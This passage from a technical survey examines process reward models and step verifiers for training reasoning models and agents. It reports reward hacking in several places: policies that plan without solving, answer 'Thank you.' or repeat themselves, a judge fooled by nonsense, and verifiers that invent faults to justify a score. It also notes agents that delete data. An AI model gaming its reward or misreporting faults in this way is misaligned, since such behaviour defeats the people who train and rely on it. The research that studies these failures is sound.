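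Jia, Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so every longer prefix that extends it is wrong too. This gives each line of trace D a clear label, but the label for the addition no longer depends on whether the addition is correct.

Where one step ends and the next begins can also change how a step is judged. Setlur and colleagues split traces at line breaks. Li and colleagues end each step at the first line break after a fixed number of tokens. Wang and colleagues place boundaries by counting the tokens the policy was most uncertain about, which worked better in their tests than steps of equal length. None of these rules guarantees that a step contains one inference.

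In trace B, splitting after the 34 gives two wrong steps. Joining the two lines gives one step whose overall claim is true, since 15% of 240, plus 14, is 50. Progress is less sensitive to where steps are split, because the progress of a merged step is the sum of the progress of its parts, but a merged step can still hide a mistake and its repair.

Self-correction makes both problems worse. A reasoning model may try an approach, find that it fails, and start again. If every prefix after an error counts as wrong, a trace in which the model fixes its mistake looks no better than one in which it builds on the mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest representing the current argument as a graph, with arrows from each statement to the conclusions that depend on it. When the model retracts a statement, that statement is removed from the graph, and the verifier checks only what remains. They offer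 this as a possible extension and haven't tested it.

Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) do something similar in practice in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*. A language model first reduces each trace to the steps that influence the final answer, and a judge then looks for errors in this summary. They argue that an abandoned approach shouldn't count as an error, since models often find the solution by exploring. This is reasonable for judging a whole trace, but it leaves the abandoned steps without labels, and the summary could omit a real mistake.

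### Learning where errors are from answers alone

Jia, Fang and colleagues also try to train a PRM to find errors without any step labels. They treat a chain of reasoning as only as strong as its weakest step. If a trace reaches a right answer, they assume all its prefixes are sound. If it reaches a wrong answer, at least one prefix must contain an error, and the PRM has to identify which.

The obvious method proved useless for locating errors. It has the PRM estimate an error probability p_t for each prefix and takes the largest as the prediction for the whole trace. Because the final prefix contains the whole trace, the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone, and it soon gave every earlier prefix a probability near zero.

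Their solution is a weighted average in which the more suspicious prefixes count for more:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Suppose the PRM gives trace C's prefixes error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The trace's overall error probability is 0.52 when α = 1. It rises to 0.87 when α = 0.2, because the last prefix then has almost all the weight.

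Since every prefix has some weight, the early ones also affect the PRM's training. Training raises all the error probabilities in a failed trace and lowers them all in a successful one. A correct opening such as "15% of 240 is 36" appears in both kinds of trace, so its error probability should stay low, while the probability for a mistaken opening rises because it appears mostly in failures. The method, called LCA, locates errors by comparing many traces.

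Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, the best possible PRM under this training objective labels every prefix correctly. The proof assumes that no set of correct prefixes is vastly more common in failed traces than in successful ones. This assumption, which they call mild, can fail on hard questions. If the policy never completes a difficult route, the route's sound first steps appear only in failed traces, and neither LCA nor sampled continuations can distinguish them from errors.

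A right answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, since some successful attempts are unsound. To measure the effect of such cases, the team started with clean labels and replaced up to 20% of the sound traces with flawed ones still labelled sound. The PRM's error-finding score fell from 64.3 to 62.0, a fairly small loss.

### How well do models find errors?

The score in that experiment comes from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which people marked the first error, if there was one. A verifier has to identify that exact step or mark the solution as error-free. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

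When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, so a strong reasoning model could already locate errors in short mathematical solutions. Small PRMs trained on inexpensive labels did much worse. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Jia, Fang and colleagues measured 40.2 for LCA and 27.8 for a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM accepted over 90% of the sound solutions in every part of the benchmark, but on the hardest part it found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Training on labels that count a step as good if any continuation succeeds may have made it this lenient, although its training problems were also easier.

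The clean-label experiment gave a much higher score, 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on human step labels. It used a different starting model, and its labels recorded whether people had found any error in the solution, which is more informative than whether the answer was right. The result suggests that accurate labels matter more for training a PRM than the location of errors does.

Choosing the best of several solutions turned out to be a different skill from locating errors. Among the five rival PRMs in the comparison, the two worst at locating errors, with scores of 27.8 and 29.1, were the two best at picking solutions with right answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, had warned that a PRM can do well at choosing answers while tolerating bad reasoning. The team also found that PRMs trained on labels from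 sampled continuations were worse at finding errors than those trained on labels from a judge model or from people. To fix this, it kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a judge model agreed on where the error was.

Agents, which act through tools over many steps, are harder to check. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. A thought or action counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to a change, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. Six leading models then tried to find the same mistakes. The table shows the best result in each area and the F1 score a judge would get by calling every run a failure, which depends only on the share of failed runs.

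| Area | Runs that failed | First mistake found exactly | F1 for spotting failed runs | F1 from calling every run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 51% | 26.8% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Computer use | 75% | 32.3% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Science | 37% | 63.2% | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Many of the wrong guesses were close. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. A close guess may be good enough for a person fixing the agent, but a reward that penalizes a misidentified step can discourage good reasoning.

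Rahman and colleagues conclude that spotting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. The last column casts doubt on this for software engineering and computer use, where the best judge barely beats a rule that ignores the run's contents. Newer models have since replaced all six judges, so these figures may understate what is possible now.

The human labels have limits too. About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so searching for the first error doesn't suit them. Of the runs that had a first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data, and more than half were in steps the labels marked as correct, so a step can help with the task and still do serious damage.

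### Training a verifier to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout. They trained it first on written analyses of agent runs and then with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdicts matched the human labels. Over 90% of the steps in the training data are correct, so a poorly designed reward could teach the verifier to approve everything.

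Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it flags. For a failed run, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\, R_c R_i + 0.3 \cdot [\text{overall verdict is right}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if Scout reports that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones. If Scout approves all 30, then R_c is 1 and R_i is 0. Their average would be a comfortable 0.5, but their product is 0. If Scout finds two of the mistakes and wrongly flags three good steps, the product is 0.59. A reward that required all 30 verdicts to be right would give 0 in both cases, so Scout would learn nothing from the improvement.

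The product has a similar problem early in training. If none of the sampled analyses finds a real mistake, they all get 0 and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The second term deals with this by rewarding a correct overall verdict. But it also gives Scout 0.3 for flagging only good steps in a failed run, where the verdict is right for the wrong reason, the same fault as in trace B.

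Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in scientific tasks absent from its training. It also helped agents by choosing among several attempts at the same task. Its choices succeeded on 90.2% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer use, against 84.3% for the best rival verifier, a lead of about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the figures were 78.0% and 77.4%, a lead of about three tasks that could easily be chance.

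### Checking the checker

A verifier that invents faults is especially dangerous for mathematical proofs, where there may be no final answer to check. DeepSeek addressed this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). Its verifier reads a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on the format of its report and on how close its score came to an expert's. The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and justifying it with faults that didn't exist.

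DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, which it calls a meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's reports. This model checks whether the reported faults are really in the proof and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose a verifier gives trace B a low score because it "should have divided by three". The score is reasonable, but the complaint is false, so R_meta should be low and lower the whole reward. A report that identified the 34 or the false addition would keep its reward. In DeepSeek's tests, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

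The second model's task is easier than the first's, since checking a specific complaint takes less work than searching a whole proof for faults. But it can't help when the verifier misses a fault, because there is no complaint to check. Only comparison with the expert's score can reveal the omission. When DeepSeek labelled new proofs automatically, it reduced this risk by running the verifier many times on each proof, so that a fault missed in one run could turn up in another.

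## Why do models learn to exploit step scores?

A policy trained against a verifier tends to drift towards whatever the verifier scores too highly. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models (PRMs) among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing time and complicates the whole process.

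DeepSeek found that PRMs were good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but that they added too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. The team also says that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and the appendix gives no measurements.

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy described a training run in which a language model judged whole solutions to mathematics problems, and its score was used as the reward. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge rated them as certainly correct. Karpathy's explanation is that the judge's own training had included no such text, so it had not learned to give it a low score.

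Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge has other blind spots. Karpathy thinks these blind spots probably get harder to find after a few rounds, though he isn't sure. He expects training against a judge to work for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

His judge read entire solutions, so the case concerns learned scorers in general rather than step scores in particular. The type of judging also matters. DeepSeek found that a language model gave robust rewards when it only had to compare a short answer with a known one. A judge of reasoning has to assess far more varied text, which gives the policy more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes.

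### Adding up the scores

A policy can exploit step scores even if every score is correct, because adding them up can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a process reward model gives +1 to every correct step, and training uses the sum. A trace with three correct steps earns 3, while a trace that correctly restates the question ten times and never answers it earns 10.

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Klassen (2016), in slides on the classic paper about it, retells the story of a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program got a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

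Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without creating such loopholes. Their method gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is the change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a trace of T steps telescope, which means that all the potentials in the middle cancel:

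$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished trace has a potential of zero, the step rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at a question. The bicycle would lose any reward it gained by riding toward the goal when it rode away again.

Suppose the potential is the policy's chance of success, which starts at 0.6, rises to 0.8 after trace C correctly reaches 36, and rises to 0.9 after it correctly reaches 50. The bonuses for C's three steps are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.9, which total −0.6. If the policy repeats "so we have 50" five times before halving, the chance stays at 0.9, so each repetition earns zero and the total is still −0.6.

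The same property means that these bonuses can't rank a right answer reached by unsound reasoning below one reached by sound reasoning. Traces A and B both get −0.6 in bonuses and 1 for the right answer, so they tie at 0.4. This method, called potential-based shaping, can speed up learning without changing which policies are best under the original reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless more is known about the task.

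Progress, as defined in the previous section, has the required form because it is a change in the chance of success. A PRM's score usually doesn't, because it rates a single step. The step-scoring version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the average score from each step's score before adding them up. This removes the bonus for average steps, but filler that scores above average still adds to the total.

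### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the reward hacking that PRMs cause to adding up step scores. They point out that when a PRM ranks finished solutions, each solution usually gets the score of its worst step, whereas in training the step scores are normally summed.

Their remedy is to use the worst step in training too. Let r₁ to r_n be the scores of a trace's n steps, and let w be the position of the lowest. The return of a step, meaning the reward that training credits to it before subtracting any baseline, becomes

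$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then sum the results as before:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With T set to 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. If several steps tie for worst, they share it.

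The table shows both rules applied to the running example, assuming a scorer that gives +1 to any step that follows correctly from the previous line and −1 to any other step.

| Trace | Step scores | Summed returns | Min-form returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |
| B | −1, −1, +1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, −0.5, 0 |
| C | +1, +1, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| D | −1, +1, +1 | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 0 |

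Summing step scores rewards the only mistake in trace D, taking 10% instead of 15%, with a return of +1 because two correct steps follow it. The min-form return puts the whole penalty on that mistake. It also gives trace B negative returns even though its answer is right, and padding a trace with correct steps cannot raise its minimum.

The drawback is that the correct 36 and 50 in trace C now get −1, the same as the halving mistake and the same as when the reward depended only on the answer. Getting 50 right doesn't make the policy more likely to halve it wrongly, although Cheng and colleagues argue that the steps before the worst one helped cause it. This defence against hacking therefore gives up one of the main reasons for scoring steps, which is to reward good steps in failed attempts.

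### How the policy cheated

To test the method, Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K's human labels. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the best earlier result they compared it with. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems, using the PRM alone, an answer check alone, or both. In the combined version, only about 800 of the problems came with answers.

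Training on summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer check. That is close to Karpathy's estimate of 10 or 20 usable steps. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The min-form version lasted until about step 270, when the policy learned to exploit the reward.

One real failed trace shows why summation does so much damage. It had three planning steps, then six attempted solution steps with several errors. Summation gave the planning steps returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every solution step a negative return. Training on these returns would therefore teach the policy to plan but not to solve. The min-form return was slightly negative for every step, with the largest penalty at the first error.

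Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of hacking:

- **Planning without solving.** Asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, the policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use. The last was to add everything up, but it never produced a number. Summation caused this by rewarding text that sounded like planning.
- **Writing everything as one step.** The software started a new step at each blank line. In one version, the baseline that training subtracts from the scores penalised responses with many steps, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. It wrote a whole geometry solution as one step, and got √545 where the right answer was 30. Using a baseline per token solved this.
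- **Not attempting the problem.** The policy answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing what comes next, so it treated a polite remark as a harmless opening and gave it a high score.

The last kind ended the min-form runs that relied on the PRM alone. Taking the minimum may encourage it, because a response with fewer steps has fewer chances to get a low score. Cheng and colleagues consider it unavoidable with this type of PRM, but checking the answers to one problem in ten was enough to prevent it in their main experiment.

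### A collapse in five steps

But an answer check doesn't always prevent a collapse. In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the answer check but doubled the weight of the process reward. Training looked healthy for 360 steps. Failed responses were often long and repetitive, but successful ones never were.

At step 361, the answer check passed some long, repetitive responses. By step 365, after only five policy updates, reward and accuracy had both dropped sharply. A few false positives were enough to cause this because each one rewarded endless repetition, which is very easy to learn.

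The team tried giving such responses no reward, using a program that detected repeated text. This barely helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program couldn't detect. The PRM missed the repetition too, since its training data contained nothing like it. Karpathy described the same pattern, in which closing one loophole leads the policy to another.

### How good were the results?

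Before the hacking began, training with the PRM worked about as well as training with answers. This comparison uses average scores over the five tests for the best saved version from each run.

| Model | Untrained | Answer check only | PRM only, min-form | Both, min-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

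The versions trained with a PRM also matched the answer-only version on one of the tests in only about 30% as many training steps. But picking the best checkpoint hides the later collapse, and identifying that checkpoint requires a test set with known answers.

The five-point lead in the middle row is less solid than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. The combined version solved nine more of them than the answer-only version (82.5% versus 60.0%), but it did slightly worse on AIME 2024. The smaller gains for the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are probably a better guide to how much the combined version helps.

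### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

Another defence is to give process reward only to traces that succeed. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, do this for questions about images. Instead of a PRM, they use a reference solution whose steps have already been checked, and a program compares the result of each step in the trace with the results in the reference. The reward is

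$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

R_right is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_steps is the share of the trace's steps that match the reference in the right order. R_cons is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the reported answer. The reward multiplies R_steps by R_right, so a trace with a wrong answer gets no credit for its steps. Padding a trace by repeating a result lowers R_steps, because the repeat adds a step but can't match the same reference step again.

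With 36, 50 and 25 as the reference results, trace A gets a reward of about 1.21. Trace B matches two of the three and gets 0.93. Traces C and D both get 0.10 for correct formatting. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.27, +0.69, −0.98 and −0.98. The method favours A over B, which an answer check can't do, but it still encourages B's errors. Trace C's good prefix still earns no credit because Li and her co-authors don't want partial matches to make up for a wrong answer.

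Matching a single reference can also penalise sound reasoning. Suppose a trace finds 15% of 240 by adding 10% (24) and 5% (12), and then correctly gets 36, 50 and 25. Only three of its five results match the reference, so it scores about 0.87, less than trace B. *StructReward* acknowledges that valid alternative solutions may get incomplete credit.

The full training procedure raised average scores on four tests by 3.6 to 4.4 points over the original models, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters. But the procedure also trained the models to imitate worked solutions and spot errors. Without a comparison to a version trained on answers alone, the results don't show how much the step reward contributed.

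The paper also warns that the consistency term isn't evidence that the model's internal reasoning is faithful. More generally, rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make the written reasoning a less accurate record of what the model does.

### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

By contrast, *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a PRM only when every attempt has failed. The running example has two right answers, so the PRM would not be used and trace C's good prefix would still get a negative advantage. If all four attempts had failed, the PRM could give good steps some credit.

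Before training, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models in the study failed every attempt on 46% and 42% of the questions in MATH, and on about 80% of those in the harder DAPO set. Using the PRM only on such questions limits how often it can override a reliable answer check, but these are also the hardest questions, where the PRM is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness fairly well on an easy test set, but much less well on DAPO, where many correct traces got low scores.

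When the PRM is active, a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step to the end, minus the group's average, all divided by the group's standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all these sums, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect training. A habit that raises every sum equally therefore doesn't increase any step's credit.

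The proof doesn't rule out padding, because extra steps don't raise every sum equally. Suppose two failed traces have three and six steps, and the PRM gives every step in both traces 0.5. The sums start at 1.5 in the short trace and 3.0 in the long one, and the average over all nine steps is 1.5. The first step of the long trace therefore gets an advantage of about +1.8, while the first step of the short trace gets zero. The risk is smaller than with a PRM that is always active, because a single right answer in the group switches the PRM off.

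### Tying each step to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the step scores mean. Their method, conditional reward modelling, trains a model to estimate h(t), the probability that a trace first goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The probability that the trace is still sound after step t is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

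and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). Over a whole trace of T steps, these rewards add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the estimated probability that the final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues had used a similar product of step probabilities to rank finished solutions.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a step's reward is at most zero. Padding can't raise the total, and any extra step that looks slightly doubtful lowers it. If the model gives trace C's steps error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the rewards are about −0.11, −0.11 and −2.30, so nearly all the penalty comes from the halving mistake.

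Much of this precision disappears if training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, as Cheng and colleagues do. Without discounting, trace C's steps would have returns of −2.51, −2.41 and −2.30. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of token-level method, so the good prefix probably fares no better here than under the min-form return.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. A 1999 result guarantees that shaping bonuses won't change which policies are best under the original reward, but this doesn't help when there is no answer check, because then there is no original reward. Training then pushes the policy to raise the model's own estimate that the answer is right, and the policy can still exploit any nonsense that gets a high estimate.

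When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against an ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and almost entirely repetitive. Another method, which ranks steps against each other, failed in the same way. With conditional reward modelling, accuracy kept improving. The average over six mathematics tests was 48.5% without any answer check, compared with 43.7% for training on answers alone and 36.9% for the ordinary PRM. Adding the answer check raised the average only to 49.7%, and lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 33.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so differences of this size may be noise.

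The link to the outcome isn't enough without step labels. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels, which show where each failed solution first went wrong. When a smaller version trained with all of these labels had to choose among 128 solutions, it chose correctly 56.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 47.6% with a tenth of the labels and to 38.2% with none, which is worse than taking a majority vote.

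The method does not scrutinize traces with right answers this way. Like LCA, it assumes that every step in them is sound. If trace B were in the training data, the reward model would learn to treat "34 + 14 = 50" as a sound step.

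## How can the sound part of a failed attempt be rewarded?

Most of the defences against reward hacking give the correct 36 and 50 in trace C roughly the same penalty as its halving mistake. Liu and colleagues avoid this with Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses the process reward model (PRM) only to find the first error in a failed trace. The PRM's scores never enter the reward. Researchers can test how well a PRM finds the first error, because benchmarks such as ProcessBench record where it is, but they can't check whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

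### How VPPO works

The policy writes eight traces for each question and labels its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. If the answer is right, the last token of the trace gets a reward of 1, and the PRM does not score the trace. If the answer is wrong, the PRM scores the steps, and the first one below 0.8 counts as the first error. The steps before that error are the good prefix. The program selects an opening part of it, called the reward prefix, and gives the last token of that part a reward of α. Liu and colleagues normally set α to 0.5. If the PRM finds no error in a failed trace, the trace gets no reward.

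Training credits each token with whatever reward arrives at that token or later. The return of token t in trace i is therefore

$$R_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ is in the reward prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program averages these returns over each trace to get R̄ᵢ, and subtracts the group's mean:

$$A_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \text{mean}(\bar{R}_1, \dots, \bar{R}_G)$$

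Suppose the steps in the running example are equally long and the reward prefix is the whole good prefix. Trace C then averages 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333, and the group mean is (1 + 1 + 0.333 + 0)/4 = 0.583. The table compares the results with GRPO's, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that the scales match.

| Steps | GRPO, undivided | VPPO | VPPO, non-negative variant |
|---|---|---|---|
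| All of A and B | +0.5 | +0.417 | +0.417 |
| C's 36 and 50 | −0.5 | −0.083 | 0 |
| C's 20 | −0.5 | −0.583 | −0.583 |
| All of D | −0.5 | −0.583 | −0.583 |

C's good steps still get a small penalty because α is below the group mean. With α = 0.5 this happens whenever at least half the attempts succeed, so on easy questions VPPO only shrinks the penalty. The variant in the last column raises any negative advantage in a reward prefix to zero. The PRM doesn't affect trace B, so its 34 and its false addition are still rewarded exactly like A's correct steps.

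VPPO makes the most difference when every attempt fails. In a group of C and three copies of D, the mean is 0.083, so C's 36 and 50 get +0.417 and every other step gets −0.083. GRPO gives no signal for this group. All-failure groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 attempts per question, nearly 45% of groups contained only failures early in training, and about 35% still did at the end.

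This group also shows why Liu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.144 here. Dividing would raise the advantage of C's good steps to about +2.9, nearly three times the advantage of a right answer under ordinary GRPO in the original group.

### Why reward less than the whole good prefix?

When Liu and colleagues rewarded the entire good prefix, the policy learned to write more and more steps. A large step that contains an error earns nothing, but if the policy splits it into smaller steps, the ones before the error become part of the good prefix and earn α. One model trained this way took 26 numbered steps to solve a short problem about linear functions.

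Their remedy is to leave the last part of the good prefix unrewarded. Splitting a step helps only the tokens that it moves across the boundary, and those tokens now get no reward. A model trained with the shorter rewarded prefix solved the same problem in four steps. Of the cuts they tried, the best was to drop as many tokens as the question contains, which raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%, compared with 34.9% for cutting a fixed 200 tokens and 34.5% for cutting a tenth of the response.

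Some good steps also lose credit because of the cut. If the question were as long as one of C's steps, only the 36 would be in the reward prefix, and the correct 50 would get −0.542, the same as the halving mistake. Real solutions are usually much longer than the question, so the loss of credit should be smaller.

Trimming doesn't remove every reason to pad. Suppose the policy reaches a hard step that it gets right half the time, and the steps after it are easy. Attempting the hard step earns 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. A restatement of the question before the attempt earns 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, averaging 0.75, so training favours the useless restatement. Trimming more than the length of the restatement cancels this advantage if the error comes right after it, but not if several other sound steps come in between. The incentive is still weaker than with summed step scores,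 because VPPO gives α only once per trace, so ten restatements earn no more in total than one. Liu and colleagues tracked the number of steps, but not whether the remaining steps were useful.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method more cautiously. A larger model solves the problem and, if its answer is right, uses that solution to find the first mistake in each failed trace. The good prefix gets λ times the advantage of a right answer, and all advantages are then shifted so that their average over all tokens is zero. Han and colleagues set λ to 0 to avoid what they call length hacking. In the running example, C's good steps would get −0.17 and its mistake −1.17. The good prefix escapes most of the penalty but earns no reward, so a group with no right answers again provides no signal. The method still beat GRPO by 7% across 12 combinations of trained model, larger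 model and subject. Nobody has compared it directly with VPPO, but the result suggests that removing the penalty may provide much of the benefit.

### How much does VPPO help?

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 8,000 competition-style problems and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks, averaging results over 16 attempts per question. One competing method includes the trace's average process reward model (PRM) score in the reward. Another scores each failed trace by the fraction of its steps that are sound.

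| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, undivided | PRM average mixed in | Fraction of sound steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The undivided version of GRPO is the fairer comparison, because VPPO also skips the division. VPPO leads it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, three quarters of that lead comes from one contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, where VPPO scored 12.9% and undivided GRPO scored 6.7%.

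The choice between VPPO's two versions also inflates the results slightly, because the ablation behind it uses the same eight benchmarks as the main results. The non-negative version worked better for Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-trained, and worse for the two base models. Liu and colleagues think the stronger model writes better openings, which should be protected more. With the less favourable version for each model, VPPO's lead over undivided GRPO falls to between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

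The results also include pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. On AIME 2024 and 2025, VPPO raised pass@128 from 49.9% to 53.4% for the smaller base model, from 53.3% to 59.9% for the larger one, and from 68.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-4B. These gains fit the idea that preserving sound openings leaves the model more ways to reach an answer. At 8 and 16 attempts, however, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with VPPO than with GRPO. A method designed to raise pass@K did about as well as VPPO at 128 attempts but was less accurate on a single attempt.

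Results were nearly the same with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.9, the average fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's, presumably because an attempt that starts well but fails receives almost as much reward as a correct answer.

### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues' theorem about good prefixes concerns a tree with H levels and two choices at each level. Exactly one path leads to the right answer, the policy starts by choosing at random, and the detector always finds where a trace leaves the correct path. Each right answer multiplies the odds of every correct choice by e^η, where η is the learning rate. Each rewarded prefix multiplies the odds of the choices it contains by e^{ηα}.

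The prefix reward lets the policy learn one level at a time instead of waiting for a complete solution. To succeed with probability 1 − ε, the expected numbers of samples satisfy, up to constants,

$$N_{\text{answer}} \gtrsim \frac{2^H}{\eta H} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{prefix}} \lesssim \frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}$$

The tree leaves out two of the main difficulties. Only one path is correct, so every good prefix leads toward the answer, whereas a real proof attempt can begin with true statements that don't help prove the result. All paths also have the same length, so the policy can't pad its attempts. The tree also leaves out the help that easier questions give in practice, because the policy learns about only one question. The theorem therefore explains why prefix rewards could help on hard problems, but not how much they would help.

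### One score for the fraction of sound steps

A simpler method gives the whole failed trace one score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, have a judge compare the trace with a reference solution and find the first error. If f is the fraction of steps before it, a failed trace earns

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f - \gamma)}}$$

With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, trace C (f = 2/3) earns 0.84 and trace D (f = 0) earns 0.007. In the group of C and three copies of D, GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The values of β and γ don't affect the advantages here, because normalising a group with only two different rewards removes the size of the gap between them.

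| Steps, in a group of C and three Ds | GRPO | Fraction of sound steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's 36 and 50 | 0 | +1.73 | +0.417 |
| C's 20 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.083 |
| All of D | 0 | −0.58 | −0.083 |

The fraction rewards C's halving mistake as strongly as its correct steps. A policy could also raise the fraction by adding true but unnecessary statements before an error, or by stopping soon after one.

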